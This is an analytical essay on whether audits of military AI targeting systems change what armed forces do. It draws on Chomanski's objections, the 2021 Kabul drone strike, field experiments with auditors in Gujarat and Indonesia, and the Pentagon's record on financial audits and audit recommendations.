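Defenders of audits can accept that courts punish wrongdoing, states pay for harm and bans prevent it, and still argue that all three need facts that auditors are well placed to supply. The most important fact may be what a commander knew. West lists what commanders should find out before relying on AI to choose targets, including how well the system distinguishes civilians, how often its data is updated and how it treats doubtful cases. A good audit report could contain all of this information.

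Such a report can change a commander's legal position. Before the sample audit, a commander whose unit killed civilians in a town could say that the supplier had reported an error rate below 1%. After reading that about three in four alarms in towns would be false, the commander could hardly claim surprise. The audit would make it much easier to prove that the commander "should have known", though it would not prove a crime. Scharf and Bazzy add that commanders have a duty to seek out information that is reasonably available, so not having read the report would be a poor defence.

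This gives some commanders a reason not to ask for an audit, so someone else should decide whether to hold one. Commanders could also cite a favourable report in their defence, arguing that it was reasonable to rely on independent experts. That argument would be fair if the auditors had examined the same version of the system under similar conditions. But if they had spent a few weeks testing its outputs in open country, a court should give their report little weight in a case about a strike on a town.

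## Do audits change what armed forces do?

An audit reduces errors only if the armed force acts on it. Taddeo and Blanchard proposed audits and other safeguards for officers who take the moral gambit, which means accepting blame in advance for whatever an unpredictable weapon does. The philosopher Chomanski (2023) objects in *A Moral Bind?* that these safeguards may have no effect, because armed forces rarely punish their own people. If the safeguards did have an effect, officers might avoid useful systems for fear of blame.

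### Will armed forces hold their own people to account?

Chomanski imagines Jay, a senior military official who takes the gambit and loses, because the weapon does serious damage that nobody predicted. Jay is now morally responsible. Chomanski argues that this responsibility should normally have some consequence for Jay, whether legal, professional or reputational. Jay may suffer from a bad conscience or outside criticism, but Chomanski doubts that a force like the US military would impose any penalty, for four reasons:

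1. Inquiries depend on what soldiers report about their own operations, and soldiers have little reason to report violations.
2. Commanders decide what happens to a case, and a thorough inquiry might expose their own bad judgement.
3. Voters and elected officials know little about distant wars, so they defer to military experts.
4. Few journalists cover the military full-time, and many of them depend on officials for access.

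The first two reasons come from a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, and the other two from a book on American foreign policy by Richard Hanania. Part of the second reason is now out of date, because since December 2023 independent military prosecutors have decided whether to charge American service members with murder, manslaughter and certain other crimes. But this changes little for honest targeting mistakes, which rarely amount to such crimes.

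#### The Kabul strike of August 2021

Chomanski's main example is an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, in the last days of the withdrawal from Afghanistan. No AI targeting system is known to have been involved. American staff followed a car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing an Islamic State attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

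The Pentagon first described the strike as necessary to prevent an attack. In September, after journalists challenged that account, it admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake. The inspector general of the US Air Force, who had no part in the operation, then led an inquiry. He found no violation of the law and attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new observations as support for what one already believes. He recommended stronger safeguards against this bias, better information sharing and a review of how staff check for civilians before a strike.

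He left discipline to commanders. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin gave the decision to the heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command, who found no grounds to punish anyone. Austin approved their recommendation in December.

This is strong evidence for Chomanski's claim about punishment, because ten civilians had died, the press was covering the case worldwide, and nobody was even reprimanded. It is weaker evidence that audits would achieve nothing, because the inspector general's recommendations did not depend on punishing anyone. About six weeks after the decision, Austin ordered the work that became the Pentagon's civilian harm programme, which included red teams designed to counter confirmation bias. Press investigations of other strikes had also put pressure on Austin, so the inquiry was not the only cause. The programme ended in 2025, so the change did not last.

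The Kabul decision could also have been different. After the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, the US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, though none faced criminal charges.

### Could audits make officers too cautious?

Chomanski's second doubt starts from an old criticism of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Critics believe that the agency waits too long to approve drugs, because people blame it if it approves a dangerous drug and patients die, but few blame it if patients die of their illness while it delays a good one.

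Henry Miller, a former FDA official, gave an example from the early 1980s. His team was ready to approve the first genetically engineered insulin after four months, although reviews then took more than two and a half years on average. His supervisor agreed the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. When the supervisor went on holiday, Miller persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign.

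In Chomanski's military version, an officer called Kay could save lives by using an autonomous weapon, but the weapon is still undergoing an ethics-based audit, and established practice discourages using a system during an audit. Kay waits, because she will face harsh blame if she uses the weapon and it fails, but none if she waits and people die.

#### The Srebrenica comparison

Chomanski cites Srebrenica as evidence that soldiers behave this way. Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys there in 1995, although UN peacekeepers were nearby. The peacekeepers' mandate arguably allowed them to use lethal force only in self-defence. The UN later gave almost all its missions a mandate to protect civilians, but peacekeepers still hardly ever used force to do so. Two international lawyers, Cedric Ryngaert and Nico Schrijver, wrote in 2015 that peacekeepers "fear penalties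 for action rather than for inaction", relying partly on a report by the UN's internal oversight office.

The comparison with Srebrenica is suggestive but loose. Chomanski does not claim that fear of blame was the main reason for the peacekeepers' passivity in 1995. The Dutch troops had only light weapons, faced a much larger force and received very little air support. Their inaction also had legal consequences. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men whom its troops had made leave their compound. But the prospect of a judgment against the state 24 years later is unlikely to influence an officer's decision at the time.

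Peacekeepers also have unusual incentives. Their governments often have little at stake in the war, the people they protect are foreigners, and orders from the UN may contradict orders from home. Chomanski suggests that these contradictory orders may explain why peacekeepers fear blame while American officers seem to escape it. An officer whose own troops are under fire could expect plenty of blame for not using a helpful weapon. Over-caution is therefore most likely with systems that mainly benefit foreign civilians, and least likely with systems that protect the officer's own troops or find enemy targets.

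The pace of strikes on Iran and the cuts to weapons testing suggest that recent American practice tends towards too little caution. Over-caution could still become a problem in another country, or under much stricter auditing.

#### When is it worth waiting for an audit?

Suppose a force's existing method hits the wrong target in 3% of strikes. A new system does so in 2% if it works as its tests suggest, but in 8% if it has a fault that the tests missed. If *q* is the chance of such a fault, the expected error rate from using the new system at once is

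(1 − *q*) × 2% + *q* × 8% = 2% + *q* × 6%.

This equals 3% when *q* is one in six. Using the old method during the audit leads to fewer wrongful strikes on average if a hidden fault is more likely than that, and to more if it is less likely. This assumes that the force makes the same number of strikes either way. Waiting for the audit also makes sense only if the auditors have a good chance of finding the fault. Kay does not calculate this, because the blame she expects does not depend on *q*.

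### Replies open to defenders of audits

Defenders can point out that the two doubts cannot both apply to the same audit, since officers have no reason to fear an audit that has no consequences. Chomanski presents the doubts as alternatives, and neither leads him to reject the moral gambit or defend the status quo. He wants more research on how each way of assigning responsibility affects two kinds of mistake: using a weapon when one shouldn't, and failing to use it when one should.

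The best way to avoid both problems may be to restrict the system instead of punishing the officer. In the sample audit, the army would stop using the module in towns, but an analyst who made an honest mistake would keep their job. Investigators would still deal with crimes. This approach removes much of the fear that Chomanski describes, but it works only if someone can enforce the restriction.

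Defenders of audits can also say that most of Chomanski's evidence concerns forces that judge themselves, which an independent audit should prevent. He answers that legislators and the public are unlikely to insist on outside control. The American record is mixed. Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, but Hegseth cut most of its staff with a memo.

Auditors can reduce over-caution by examining decisions not to use a system as well as decisions to use it. They might ask Kay why she waited and what happened as a result. During the audit, the force could also let her use the weapon in conditions where it has already performed well. A favourable report might even make officers bolder, since they could cite it in their defence.

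Finally, Chomanski argues that the failings of real armies are relevant to Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal because they were recommending institutions for the real world. He rejects the possible defence that they were describing an ideal, adding that nobody would need ethics audits if everyone behaved ideally.

### Experiments with auditors

#### Pollution in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The regulator could strike off inaccurate auditors, and no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The plants reported paying about 24,000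 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The two-year experiment included 473 plants in two industrial regions. In each region, the researchers randomly chose half the plants for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
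3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits.
4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had the agency repeat readings at some of the other plants, to see how honest audits were under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest people.

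The plants responded by cutting average emissions 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Random re-checks work partly because an auditor who cheats repeatedly is likely to get caught. If a second team has a 20% chance of checking each report, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of going undetected, assuming the second team recognises every false report it checks.

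The researchers introduced the four parts together, so they could not tell from the experiment which mattered most. The result also depended on the regulator's power to close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The regulator reserved the harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

#### Village roads in Indonesia

The economist Benjamin Olken published an experiment in 2007 on theft from road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects. In a random group of villages, officials learned before construction that their project would definitely be audited. To measure the theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what each road had cost and compared this with the village's accounts.

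Making an audit certain reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points, from more than a quarter. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average.

Even so, most of the theft continued. Officials who expected an audit also hired more of their relatives, so some of the corruption moved to places the auditors were less likely to look. A targeting unit might similarly start settling doubtful cases in a chat group that the auditors never see.

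### Do audits of AI lead to change?

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms, consultants and companies. It found that only some of this work led to changes. Academics usually measured a problem, such as bias, without demanding a specific remedy. Of the academic studies on particular products, models or algorithms, only 14% had the word "accountability" in their abstracts.

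The reviewers judged that journalists had the greatest effect. Their findings helped, for example, to end the use of an American algorithm for liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. Regulators with legal powers also got results. Britain's data protection authority fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

An audit may achieve much less when the audited company controls it. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit of its tools and decided what the auditors would examine. It did not announce that it would stop using facial analysis until after a campaign group had complained to a federal regulator.

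Birhane and colleagues concluded that audits have more effect when auditors name a specific target and say what should change. An audit's goals, design, scope and communication mattered more than its timing or the type of auditor. But the review cannot show what share of audits succeed, because the researchers chose prominent examples from outside academia and effects are often hard to detect or appear only years later. They warn against treating audits as a complete solution.

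Inioluwa Deborah Raji, one of the reviewers, had earlier worked with Joy Buolamwini to study the effect of a single audit. In 2018, that audit named three companies whose software often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. Within about seven months, all three had released new versions, and their error rates for these women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the audit had not named still had error rates of 23% and 31% for the same group. The comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that public naming helped.

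A legal duty to audit may achieve little if nobody enforces it. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish their audits, but Lucas Wright and colleagues found only 18 audit reports when they checked 391 employers in early 2024. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether it covers their software. A defence ministry could avoid audits in a similar way if it can decide for itself which software counts as a weapon.

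Journalists and academics could often test civilian products from outside, but they cannot run their own images through a secret targeting system. Outside testing therefore has much less scope to bring about change in defence.

### How the Pentagon responds to auditors

#### Nine failed financial audits

Auditors have examined the Pentagon's accounts in full every year since 2018, and the department as a whole has never passed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026) reported the latest failure in November 2026. In that audit, 14 of the 25 units with separate accounts passed, up from 11 the year before. For the first time, the units that passed held most of the department's assets (56%). By law, the whole department must pass by the end of 2028.

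The main obstacle is poor records. In the 2025 audit, the department could not give auditors enough evidence to judge whether its accounts were right. *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, shows how slowly the department is fixing the underlying problems. Auditors closed 1,004 of the 2,972 findings open at the end of fiscal year 2024, or about a third. In the following year's audit, they issued or reissued 2,473.

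The audits have nevertheless done some good. Between 2019 and 2023, parts of the department found more than $16 billion in untracked property and stock. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the forces, was able to fill about 59,000 overdue orders as a result of the audit.

In early 2026, the Pentagon changed its approach in a way that may help it pass its financial audit without fixing the faulty controls that make its figures unreliable. Staff will concentrate on finding evidence for the largest figures in the accounts, using AI tools and large samples that they check by hand. Fixing the controls will not be a priority for at least two years. Khan welcomed the renewed effort but doubted that the results would last. An army could respond to an audit of its targeting in the same way, by tidying up the records most likely to be sampled while analysts keep approving labels without looking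 at the footage.

Failing audits has not obviously cost the department money. For fiscal year 2027, the president requested $1.5 trillion for it, 44% more than the year before.

#### What happens to recommendations

| Auditor | Age of the recommendations | Pentagon carried out | Whole government carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, November 2023 | 4 years | 69% | 75% |
| GAO, January 2026 | 5 years | 67% | 77% |

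The Pentagon carries out about two-thirds of what GAO recommends, which suggests that it does not simply ignore the auditors. However, the gap between its implementation rate and the rest of the government's widened, and the number of open recommendations rose from 1,447 in June 2024 to 1,567 in July 2026. The newer figures come from GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Hegseth, and the older ones from an earlier letter to the department with the same title. These figures cover all kinds of recommendations, from shipyards to accounting, and GAO did not report a separate rate for targeting or AI.

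The US Department of Defense usually agrees with its auditors but is slow to act. The Pentagon inspector general's *Compendium of Open Office of Inspector General Recommendations* lists 1,354 recommendations that were open in March 2023. Managers had agreed to act on 1,230 of them, or 91%, yet 1,030 had already appeared in earlier editions. Federal News Network's *Pentagon IG highlights more than 1,500 open recommendations* described the same pattern in 2018 and noted that many of the recommended changes were complex and needed other offices to cooperate.

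Software that changes every month can do a lot of harm if armed forces take five years to act on an audit recommendation. The GAO, for example, warned about the military's target database six years before the Minab strike.

Evidence on whether armed forces act on audits of their AI is only starting to emerge. In June 2026, DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check on the inspector general's AI recommendations, but it contains no findings (DoW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name). An earlier report by the inspector general had urged the Pentagon's AI office to review its guidance and decide which parts to keep, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

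### Which features make an audit effective?

Only the experiments in Gujarat and Indonesia compared randomly chosen groups, and neither involved AI or an armed force. The other evidence is less certain, but it suggests some of the same features:

| Feature | Evidence | Does it carry over to military AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The audited body neither chooses nor pays the auditor | Gujarat; HireVue as a contrary case | Yes for suppliers, whose position resembles that of the factories; national audit offices already work this way |
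| A second team re-checks some of the work | Gujarat | Yes for labels on stored footage, but rarely for who was inside a destroyed house |
| Auditors or engineers measure results as well as paperwork | Indonesian roads | Partly; auditors can plant known errors in an exercise, but often cannot establish the truth about real strikes |
| The audit names a system and a specific change | Face-analysis companies; the review by Birhane and colleagues | Partly, because secrecy limits public pressure |
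| Someone can impose a cost for failure | Gujarat's regulator; the Pentagon's accounts as a contrary case | Poorly, unless parliament or the ministry creates such a power |
| Auditors return to see what has changed | The backlog of Pentagon recommendations shows the need | Yes, but they would have to return within months |

The findings probably apply best to suppliers. A company that sells targeting software wants a good report for much the same reason as a factory in Gujarat, and the ministry can withhold payment if the report is bad. To copy the experiment, the ministry could assign auditors at random from a list of firms with security clearances, pay them from a central fund and have its test office repeat a fifth of their tests.

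The lessons of the Gujarat audit experiment carry over less well to the armed force itself. The regulator there helped run the experiment and wanted accurate readings, whereas a ministry may prefer not to know how often its own forces hit the wrong target. No outside regulator can close a drone unit, and a government at war will be reluctant to give up a system it believes is helping it win. The GAO points out that Congress can hold hearings, write recommendations into law or withhold funds. Before a war begins, a legislature could release each year's money for a targeting system only after auditors confirm that the force has fixed the faults they found.
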